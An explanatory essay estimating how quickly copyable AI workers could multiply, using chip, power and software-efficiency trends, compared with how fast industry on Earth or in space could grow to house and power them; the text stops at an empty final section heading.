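# How Fast AI Populations Could Grow Compared with Industry in Space, and What Falls on Earth in the Meantime

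## What is being compared, and why does the order of arrival matter?

An AI worker is a computer program that does a job an employer would otherwise hire a person to do, and the AI population is the number of such workers that can run at once. A copy of a trained program has the original's skills from the moment it starts, so it needs no upbringing or schooling, only a chip and electricity. If companies keep adding copies for as long as a copy earns more than it costs, the population grows until power, land, metals, or the planet's capacity to shed heat runs short. People live on the same land and use the same power, so this growth also puts pressure on the resources they hold.

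A common answer to this worry is that space has far more resources. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman put the solar energy and cooling capacity of the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times Earth's. That helps only if someone can use it in time. AI computing capacity now doubles in months, and there is no industry beyond Earth that could take over the growth. If space industry reaches a useful size first, new AI workers can run there and the load on Earth stays small. If it comes later, Earth has to supply all the energy, land and materials in the meantime. That load is the interim demand, which depends on how fast AI grows and how long space industry takes to reach a useful size.

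### Why copies multiply

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that the poor could never escape poverty for good. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's summary (2009), better conditions meant more surviving children, population outgrew the food supply, and most people fell back to an income that barely kept them alive. His prediction proved wrong, and the economics site Econlib calls the model "a colossal failure for centuries" as an account of biological humans.

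*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) attributes that failure to two things that slowed population growth. People in rich countries want far fewer children than they could support, and human reproduction is slow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and that child needs about 15 years before it can have children. The world economy therefore outgrew the world's population, and average income rose. The second limit does not apply to minds in software, and the first may not either. Bostrom thought a population of them might double in "days or less", but that figure covers only copying. Each copy also needs hardware to run on, and chip factories can't be built in days, so the supply of hardware limits how fast the population can grow.

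*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), works out the economics of "uploads", software models of particular human brains (later also called emulations, or ems). His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can instead borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. So she keeps making copies until the wage for contract lawyers falls to the lowest she will accept. Most uploads might refuse to live this way, but a handful of willing ones can fill the whole profession, so many lawyers lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rises.

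Hanson saw two places where the process could stop. One is a limit of values, where no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The other is subsistence, where a still lower income would cut a worker's output so much that the worker could not afford even the lower standard of living. He expected the limit of values to give way, because copying favours whoever accepts the least, and lenders would seek those people out. Years later, he told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would be the rent and running cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to bring two competitors into the trade. With a million copies, the training cost per copy is close to zero, and most of the wage covers the hardware.

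Hanson was writing about human minds, and assumed that AI built from scratch would come later. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, extend the reasoning to digital minds in general. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost. The number of digital minds then grows exponentially or faster until something else limits it. As natural resources become that limit, wages fall towards what a machine needs to keep running, which may be less than a human needs to live.

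The argument is simpler for software that a company owns, because it depends only on the owner's costs and not on the program's own idea of a life worth living. But it is also weaker, because a company that alone owns the best AI worker might limit the number of copies to keep its prices up. Hanson expected some families of uploads to centralise their decisions about copying for the same reason. Competition between several developers would remove that incentive.

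The timing of the squeeze is less certain than its direction. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which machines at first take only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, and human wages rise along with computer productivity. Once machines do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The research group Epoch AI also sees a fair chance that technical progress holds wages up for a while, but it expects land and energy to determine wages in the long run, because investment cannot make more of them. That premise is roughly right on Earth, and investing in space industry is the only way around it, at least for energy.

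### Permission and money

None of this happens unless someone allows the copying and someone pays for it. Hanson's conditions are that copying is cheap and that enough uploads want to copy themselves, have the means and are free to do it.

Money looks like the smaller obstacle. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a Malthusian state is inevitable in the long run. Shulman replied that AI copies can repay the resources that went into them very quickly, which makes them easy to finance, and that a single system or organisation bent on copying would be enough to bring such a state about. He did not think the outcome inevitable. Shared norms could prevent it, and secure property rights could confine it, since anyone who copies without restraint divides only their own holdings among more minds.

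A common pool removes that protection. Suppose a tax on natural resources pays an equal income to every mind above some level of complexity. Whoever copies themselves fastest collects the most, and the payment per head drops almost at once to the cost of running one more AI. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, draws the same distinction: population rises to the resource limit if newcomers draw on a shared fund, but need not if parents must endow their offspring from their own wealth.

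Whether governments will allow copying is harder to predict. Hanson expected a ban in one country only to delay copying until another country went ahead. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) warns that the Malthusian condition could set in abruptly for digital minds, so a population policy may have to be in place beforehand. The argument therefore applies only where copying is legal and profitable. It rests on economic reasoning because nobody has yet observed how an economy of copyable workers develops.

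Where the condition does hold, people can lose out in two ways, which Bostrom distinguishes for any group that faces fitter competitors. They may gradually lose everything they own, or they may keep all of it but hold a shrinking share of a growing total. Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise based on the second case, in which humans receive 0.01% of all resources and the other 99.99% goes to digital minds that get far more welfare out of each unit. They estimate that humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be so large.

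### How much power the world uses

Whether 0.01% would be plenty depends on the total at the time, and energy is the easiest resource to quantify. Watts measure how fast something uses energy. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*, an old-fashioned light bulb uses 40 to 100 watts and a microwave oven uses about 1,000. A human brain uses about 20. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to run a million microwave ovens at once. A terawatt is a thousand gigawatts, and a petawatt is a thousand terawatts.

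World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and a watt is one joule per second, so 600 exajoules a year is about 19 terawatts. This includes all fuel as well as electricity, and roughly two-thirds of it ends up as waste heat. For 8 billion people, it comes to about 2,400 watts each, enough to run a couple of microwave ovens constantly.

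The US Department of Energy (2016) puts the solar energy striking Earth at 173,000 terawatts, which is about 9,000 times present world energy use. This is the amount at the top of the atmosphere, an average of 340 watts per square metre over the whole planet. Less reaches the ground, and solar panels capture only part of that.

The 0.01% share of today's 19 terawatts is 1.9 gigawatts, or about a quarter of a watt per person, while a human body alone needs about 100 watts. If total power grew to 2 billion times Earth's own solar budget, the same share would be 200,000 times that budget. The compromise is therefore generous to people once space industry has grown up, but it would kill them if applied before then, so it would have to start late or with a much bigger human share.

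### What steady doubling does

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has doubling time T, its size after time t is N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Suppose that AI data centres draw 1 gigawatt of power and that their draw doubles every year. After ten years they draw 1,024 gigawatts, a little over 1 terawatt. The tenth year adds 512 gigawatts, slightly more than the 511 added over the previous nine years.

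However long steady doubling continues, the last doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones combined. The same is true of the energy consumed along the way, and of land and metal if each gigawatt needs a fixed amount of them. Most of the interim demand therefore falls in the short period just before relief comes. There is also little warning, because three doublings before the load reaches a limit, it is only an eighth of that limit and can look harmless.

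Each AI doubling time by which space industry is late doubles the peak load on Earth, so a delay of three doubling times makes the peak eight times as high. How much the load grows during the wait depends on the length of the wait divided by the doubling time. The table shows this for a ten-year wait starting from 1 gigawatt, with figures that are illustrative arithmetic and not a forecast.

| Doubling time of AI power demand | Doublings in ten years | Demand at the end |
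|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 gigawatts |
| 2 years | 5 | 32 gigawatts |
| 1 year | 10 | about 1 terawatt |
| 6 months | 20 | about 1 petawatt |

The bottom row is about 55 times everything the world now uses. Growth is unlikely to hold steady all the way there, since shortages of chips, money or grid connections would slow it. A slowdown would make the last doubling take longer, but the doubling would be just as large.

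Ordinary experience is a poor guide to such speeds. According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand grew six-fold in the past 75 years, or one doubling every 29 years. Growing from 19 terawatts to the power of all the sunlight that strikes Earth would take about 13 doublings, which is nearly four centuries at the historical pace but 13 years at one doubling a year. Fast doubling also produces wealth. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that after six doublings of the world economy, 5% of output would be enough to pay every human $40,000 a year.

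### Three things that grow

Copying an AI program takes almost no time, so how fast the AI population grows depends on how quickly companies install chips and how quickly better software lets each chip run more workers.

AI depends on industry on Earth for chips, buildings and power. That industry has grown far more slowly than AI computing, and software gains alone cannot keep the AI population growing faster than industry for long. But industrial growth might speed up a great deal if AI and robots took over building robots, factories and power plants. This prospect is called an industrial explosion.

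Industry in space could begin with computers built in factories on Earth and then launched. To grow without depending on those factories, it would have to become a self-replicating space industry, with mines and factories that use local material to make most of what they need to expand. In published designs, such an industry takes years to decades to reach a useful size.

Even if industry in space arrived in time, it would only postpone the limit. A factor of 2 billion is about 31 doublings, or 31 years at one doubling a year. Beyond the solar system, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 17* points out, the reachable volume grows at most with the cube of time, so a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow it too.

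## How fast can the number of AI workers double?

How many AI workers can run at once depends on the power their data centres receive, the number of calculations that chips get out of each joule, and the number of calculations per second that one worker needs:

workers running = power supply × calculations per joule ÷ calculations per second per worker

The product of the first two terms is compute, measured in calculations per second. Dividing it by the compute one worker needs gives the number of workers.

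Because the terms multiply, their growth factors do too. Suppose that in a year power doubles, chips come to do 1.4 times as many calculations per joule, and better software lets a worker do the same job with a third of the calculations. The number of workers then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 × 3, or 8.4. The growth rates add when they are measured in doublings per year.

| Term | Change in a year | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
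|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | × 2 | 1.0 | 12 months |
| Calculations per joule | × 1.4 | 0.5 | 25 months |
| Workers per unit of compute | × 3 | 1.6 | 8 months |
| Workers running | × 8.4 | 3.1 | 4 months |

All three inputs are close to recent trends, though the software figure is the least certain. The load on Earth follows the top row. At these rates, the population would grow a thousandfold in a little over three years, and its power use less than tenfold. Once chips and software stop improving, the population can grow no faster than its power supply.

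### A count for today's chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures different AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million of those were running, since installation takes time. Epoch AI also estimates that all 20 million would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and networking, or 1,500 watts each.

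An H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion calculations per joule at 16-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At its rated power of 700 watts, that is about 10^15 calculations per second, so twenty million H100-equivalents do about 2 × 10^22 per second.

The computing power one AI worker needs is much harder to estimate. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons. He concluded that matching the brain probably takes between 10^13 and 10^17 calculations per second, and that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

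If a worker needs 10^15 operations per second, one H100 can run one worker. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could run 20 million workers on 1,500 watts each, less than the average person's 2,400-watt share of world energy use. They could run 2 billion workers on 15 watts each at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but only 200,000 on 150 kilowatts each at the top. These figures count hardware and do not show that today's programs can do everything a person does at work.

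Estimates that start from software give similar numbers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each request contains 25,000 tokens, as is typical for coding agents, the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per copy, roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, about 170 million copies could run at once.

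Each copy, running continuously, would write 3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million tokens a day on average, so one copy would write about as much as three of them use. Some Apple engineers have a daily budget that would buy 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6, about eight times what one copy would write.

### How fast compute is growing

Chip makers do not publish complete sales figures, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports. It counts chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet, and does not subtract chips that have been retired. Most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

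In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. It fitted this trend to quarterly sales, although the headline refers to total capacity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that quarterly sales have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The estimates probably differ mostly because only the January one covers 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT.

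Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, while the compute added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales do because there are so few older chips. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock will grow by a factor of about 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027, then settle at 2.5 a year.

Growth has clearly slowed since 2023, but it is uncertain whether it has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. By contrast, the compute that Broadcom shipped in Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch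 AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI found in an earlier count that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019. The present pace therefore looks more like a return to that older trend than a collapse.

The size of the largest single data centre is a poor guide to the world total, because a company can set a record by putting more of its chips in one place even if the world's supply grows more slowly. Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 held it in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 in Memphis now holds it with 1.5 million. Growth in the record may soon slow. Meta plans to reach 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which would mean a doubling time of about 11 months from today's record.

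### Power, and what chips get out of it

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 30 gigawatts for the end of 2025 by multiplying the rated power of every chip by 2.5, to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. The figure is for all chips running at full load, so actual use is lower. Thirty gigawatts is about as much electricity as New York State uses at its peak, but only 0.16% of the 19 terawatts the world uses across all forms of energy.

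There is no equally precise figure for late 2026, but Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, put AI's power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts and found that data centres' power needs were roughly doubling every year. If that trend continues to 2030, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of US industry in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the power of the largest single site and seven months for its compute.

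Better chips account for the difference. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its power capacity over time, so its figures can be used to check this estimate. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's capacity grows from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its compute grows about 17-fold. Its compute per watt therefore grew by about 34% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds the same 34% for leading AI supercomputers since 2019, with power doubling and performance growing 2.5-fold each year.

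The gains are uneven, though. In the sales data, Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, counts as about 2.5 H100s but has twice the rated power, so it does only about a quarter more calculations per watt than the H100, which is three years older. The B300 does much better at 4-bit precision, which is often enough for running a model, but the H100-equivalent measure doesn't count that. The efficiency term in the identity therefore depends partly on how much precision a worker's calculations need.

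### How much cheaper each worker gets

No public statistic shows how many calculations a given job takes. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* notes that companies rarely release figures on the efficiency of inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Researchers therefore look at prices, which should fall as efficiency improves if sellers compete.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls five- to tenfold a year. Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study that it cites found that prices fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 on another, and Epoch AI gives a range from 9 to 900, depending on the level of performance.

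Such figures can't go directly into the identity, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. *The Price of Progress* removes those effects by looking only at open models, which any company can host in competition with others, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall, about threefold a year, is due to software.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the threefold figure but attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. If that is right, the software gain depends on compute, because developers must first train the larger model. A halt in chip supply would then also slow the fall in the number of calculations each AI worker needs. Benchmarks may also overstate the gain, because a small model that matches a large one on a test may still be worse at a whole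 job.

With stock growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year and a threefold software gain, the number of workers at a fixed level of ability can grow about 7.5 to 9 times a year, doubling about every four months. The power they run on doubles every twelve months.

### What AI researchers could add

AI already does part of the research behind these gains. If AI did nearly all of that research, software efficiency could grow faster without any new chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a loop in which AI researchers make the software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers, which then improve the software further.

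Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much progress extra research produces. Suppose research effort doubles while the number of chips stays the same. If software efficiency then more than doubles, each round produces more new researchers than the last, and the doublings come faster and faster. If efficiency less than doubles, each round is weaker and the process slows down. Estimates from past research allow for either case, although 80,000 Hours sees a good chance that efficiency would more than double.

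In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, built a model that includes both the feedback and its limits. He estimated that one year would most likely bring three years' worth of AI progress, and possibly as much as ten. If each year's worth of progress triples the number of workers, three years' worth would turn 10 million workers into 270 million within a year, doubling them every two and a half months with no new chips or extra power. Ten years' worth would multiply the number by 59,000, doubling it every three weeks. Nobody knows whether today's software is inefficient enough to allow a gain that large.

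The main objection is that thinking is only one part of AI research. Researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests. If a project takes four days of thinking and coding and six days of waiting for experiments, infinitely fast researchers would only shorten it from ten days to six. Experiments currently use a lot of compute. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run takes less than a quarter of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes on experiments, dead ends and models that are never released.

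That figure also supports the opposing view, because better researchers could avoid many of the dead ends, and more efficient software reduces the computing needed for each experiment. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and identifying them takes a large experiment. Past data doesn't resolve the disagreement, since AI companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time. The objection is a stronger reason to doubt a doubling time of three weeks than one of two or three months. A threefold speed-up requires only that AI researchers make three times as much progress from each year of experiments, while a tenfold speed-up leaves very little time to run any.

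Hanson estimated similar speeds long before, using a different method. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he treated economic history as a series of periods of steady growth. World output doubled about every quarter of a million years among hunters, every thousand years or so among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. He argued that if the next change in growth rate were as large as the earlier ones, output could double in about two weeks or less. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes an economy of emulations that doubles roughly every month.

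Those doubling times are for the whole economy, including the factories that make the emulations' hardware. That is a far stronger claim than saying that copying is fast or software will improve, and two or three past changes are thin evidence for it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has been doubling about every month. That is the pace Hanson described, but a small group can increase its use that fast by drawing on chips that already exist, and the world as a whole cannot.

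### From compute to workers

Only part of the world's AI compute runs AI workers, and much of the rest goes into training and research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, Epoch AI estimates. The five leading developers together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year. The remainder runs other companies' models and other systems, such as those that choose posts and adverts on social media. If these shares stay constant, they reduce the number of workers but not its growth rate. If a developer with an even split stopped all research and used every chip to run workers, it would get a single doubling.

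Larger models matter more, because they affect the growth rate. Developers have used much of each efficiency gain to build models that can do harder jobs, and Ostrovsky notes that the growth of models has outweighed the savings in energy. A model may also generate more reasoning before it answers, or process more text at once. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, the Blackwell chips can generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million when it contains 128,000. The same chips running the same model would therefore support one-fortieth as many workers if each had to handle the longer requests. Doubling every four months is thus an upper limit on growth for workers of fixed ability, and companies may well choose to run fewer, better workers instead.

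Hardware designed for agents offsets some of this. Peak operations per second are an imperfect measure, because long tasks often wait for data from memory. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, so the H100-equivalent may understate how quickly the number of agents can grow.

Carlsmith's range for the compute that one worker needs covers a factor of 10,000. This uncertainty affects the size of the population but not its growth rate. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, so if the population doubles every four months, two people at opposite ends of the range would disagree by a little over four years on when it reaches any given number. They could still agree on how much power it draws, because that depends on the number of chips.

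Demand could fall behind too, although nothing suggests it has yet. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4 times a year. The comparison is rough because it relies on token counts from Google and from all providers, which mix small and large models. Prices also support the view that demand was growing faster, since the cost of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% that year.

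Demand will probably become a limit later. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI workers could act only through computers, the boom would end when another chip earned less than it cost, perhaps when everyone already had a hundred experts checking every small decision. Robots would extend demand to physical work. Without them, the AI population might stop growing even with power to spare.

### Chip factories

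Software can raise the number of AI workers per chip, but the chips come from a few very complex factories. An AI chip needs processors cut from silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI treats these three as the key components and tracks their supply. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip. A new factory for advanced processors usually takes two years or more to build and equip.

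Epoch AI's *AI chips* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Part of the improvement in chips also comes from using more silicon, which takes more factory output. A Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon where an H100 has one, and this accounts for a good share of its extra speed.

Even so, there is evidence that output can rise quickly. The number of chips Broadcom shipped for Google grew by about 65% in one quarter of 2026. This does not prove that factories expanded that fast, because Google may have obtained wafers or memory that other buyers would have used. Worldwide sales are a better guide, and they grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

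The longer record shows that investment in chips has bought a great deal of computing power, but over decades. Between 1971 and 2011, 80,000 Hours reports, investment in semiconductors grew 18 times while the computing power of a chip grew a million times. That is about five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment, and one doubling of computing power every two years. AI workers who designed chips and ran factories might match that return on investment or improve on it. However, much of the past gain came from making transistors smaller, which gets harder as they approach the size of atoms.

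Recent growth has relied mostly on spending. Chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI, so growth of 2.5 times a year requires spending to rise by about 68% a year. Investment in AI chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. At 68% a year it would exceed today's world output in about nine years, so the trend must end before then unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion about the leading developers, whose compute has grown fourfold a year partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips.

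Money may run short well before that. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that investment by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow later that year. But in August, it judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in the leading developers' compute.

If spending levelled off, sales of compute would still grow by 49% a year as long as chips kept improving at the present rate, and growth in the stock of compute would eventually slow to the same pace. With a threefold yearly software gain as well, the number of workers would double about every five and a half months, compared with four today. If the stock of chips stopped growing, software alone would double the number of workers about every eight months until the software gains ran out. The population could grow much faster than now for more than a few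 years only if chip factories, and the buildings, machines and power stations they depend on, multiplied faster than they ever have.

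## How fast can industry on Earth grow to house and power them?

World energy use has doubled about every 29 years, while the power needs of AI data centres now double about every year. AI can grow this much faster for now because it uses so little of the world's energy. Starting from 30 gigawatts and doubling yearly, AI would need a little over nine years to use as much power as the world does today. Well before then, either industry would have to grow far faster than it ever has, or AI's growth would have to slow.

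Industry grows slowly partly because it depends on people. A firm that wants to double its factories needs more workers to build and run them, and factories can't make workers. In an industrial explosion, AI and robots would do all of that work, so factories could make the robots that staff new factories. Estimates of how long industry would then take to double range from a few days to a few years.

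### Why factories lag behind software

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that physical growth will start later than growth in AI software and be slower at first. AI can learn office work from documents, meeting notes and screen recordings, but comparable records of physical work are expensive to collect. Physical jobs are also more varied. Robots also improve more slowly than the technology behind AI. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots double in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for the computing power a dollar buys and a year or less for AI software.

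Delays also matter. A developer that has trained a capable AI can run millions of copies at once, while a company with a perfect robot design would still need years to make millions of robots. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training a leading AI model takes about three months, introducing a new chip technology in existing factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years.

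Chip production is the slowest of these processes but also the most dependable. Doubling the number of robots can double how many new ones they build, as long as materials last, while doubling the number of researchers may not double the ideas they find. For that reason, Forethought gives chip production roughly an 80% chance of speeding up over time once robots do all the work, and AI software roughly 50%, though both figures are guesses.

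### From better-run workshops to robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow their work, advise them, and reorganise the whole factory based on what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double the output of the average worker, that better management would triple the output of the average firm, and that office workers who lost their jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

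The tenfold estimate looks too high. The calculation treats labour as the only limit, but ten times the output would also need far more steel, machinery and electricity. The threefold gain from management comes from comparing average firms with roughly the best 2% or 3%. In US productivity statistics, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and management explains only part of that difference.

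Robots then replace the human workers. A large set of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the set as a whole can reproduce even if no single robot can copy itself. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast it could double with today's machines and plenty of AI to direct them.

The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about half as much value as its buildings and equipment were worth, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to reproduce themselves. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

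The second method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who earn $40,000 each, because it works day and night and is twice as productive as the average person. It pays for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly costs more, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Free AI planning and design could lower it to about one year. *The Industrial Explosion* treats this method as less reliable, and the appendix to its forum version concludes with a more cautious first doubling time of "a few years".

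Growth could then speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. Davidson and Hadshar expect the time it takes the number of robots to double to halve after every one to five doublings. They extend this trend from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, the number that could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. Their middle estimate for the final doubling time is a few hours.

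That result depends heavily on the starting point. Humanoid robots have about 30 doublings left because there are so few of them. Energy use has only nine before it reaches 5% of the sunlight hitting Earth, which is about 500 times what the world uses now. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, it falls to six or seven weeks after nine. The authors acknowledge that their calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, any of which might improve more slowly than robots.

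The last stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that assemble products from tiny pieces or even single atoms. Small things reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface per gram through which to take in material. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate on the animals, because a bacterium may be too simple to build a complicated machine, and conclude that tiny robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

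A reader of the forum version asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate. One author agreed that it was wrong to call the animals an upper bound, and said the estimate could be too high or too low. A superintelligent AI might design something that reproduces faster than a fruit fly, but a fruit fly only has to copy itself, not a whole economy. The comparison shows that matter can reproduce in days, but it gives little evidence about whether machines that make steel, cables and chips could do the same.

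### How fast today's factories could copy themselves

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) starts instead from detailed records of existing industry. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. His series first assumes that AI and robots replace every worker but production methods stay the same.

The calculation uses input-output tables, for which the US government asks businesses what they buy and from whom. One entry shows how many dollars' worth of electricity go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, another how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according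 to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.)

Suppose that people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate, g. The output of each kind of good then has three uses:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

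Each of the 398 industries has one such equation. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the highest g that satisfies all of them. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

For example, an economy with a single industry might have equipment worth $100 billion and make goods worth $150 billion a year. It uses up $80 billion of those goods as materials and $10 billion to replace equipment. The other $60 billion becomes new equipment, so the growth rate, g, is 0.6 a year. New equipment starts producing immediately, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ g, or about 14 months.

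The real US figure is very close to this. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds a rate of 0.61 a year if labour is free and factories keep their present hours. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. Robots need no nights or weekends off, so Binder also considers factories that work wartime hours, with normal stops for maintenance, and a theoretical maximum in which factories never stop. He then adds the costs that the assumption of free labour leaves out.

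| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at wartime hours | Doubling time with no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and AI | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| Moderate saving | 26 months | 15 months |

Robots and AI add little because they pay for themselves quickly. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and recovers its cost in six weeks. For the robot's "brain", he uses Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 calculations per second. If that figure is right, one eight-chip server can replace more than a hundred workers.

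Consumption slows growth the most. In the last row, people consume a little under half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest, which nearly doubles the doubling time. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. This is the main reason factories that could double in a year now take decades to do so. Extra factories are of little use without people to staff them.

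Growth also depends on the energy source, and the headline doubling time of about a year rests on a favorable assumption about it. Binder allows for the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling the equipment that mining needs. When he models an all-electric economy directly, before accounting for delays and consumption, the growth rate at wartime hours falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power, even at the prices he expects for 2030. These rates give doubling times of 17 and 18 months. The solar version stores only four hours of power, and Binder has agreed with a reader that this is not enough. If the growing economy has to run on solar power with existing technology, two years is therefore a better estimate than one, even if it reinvests everything.

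### Changing what the economy makes

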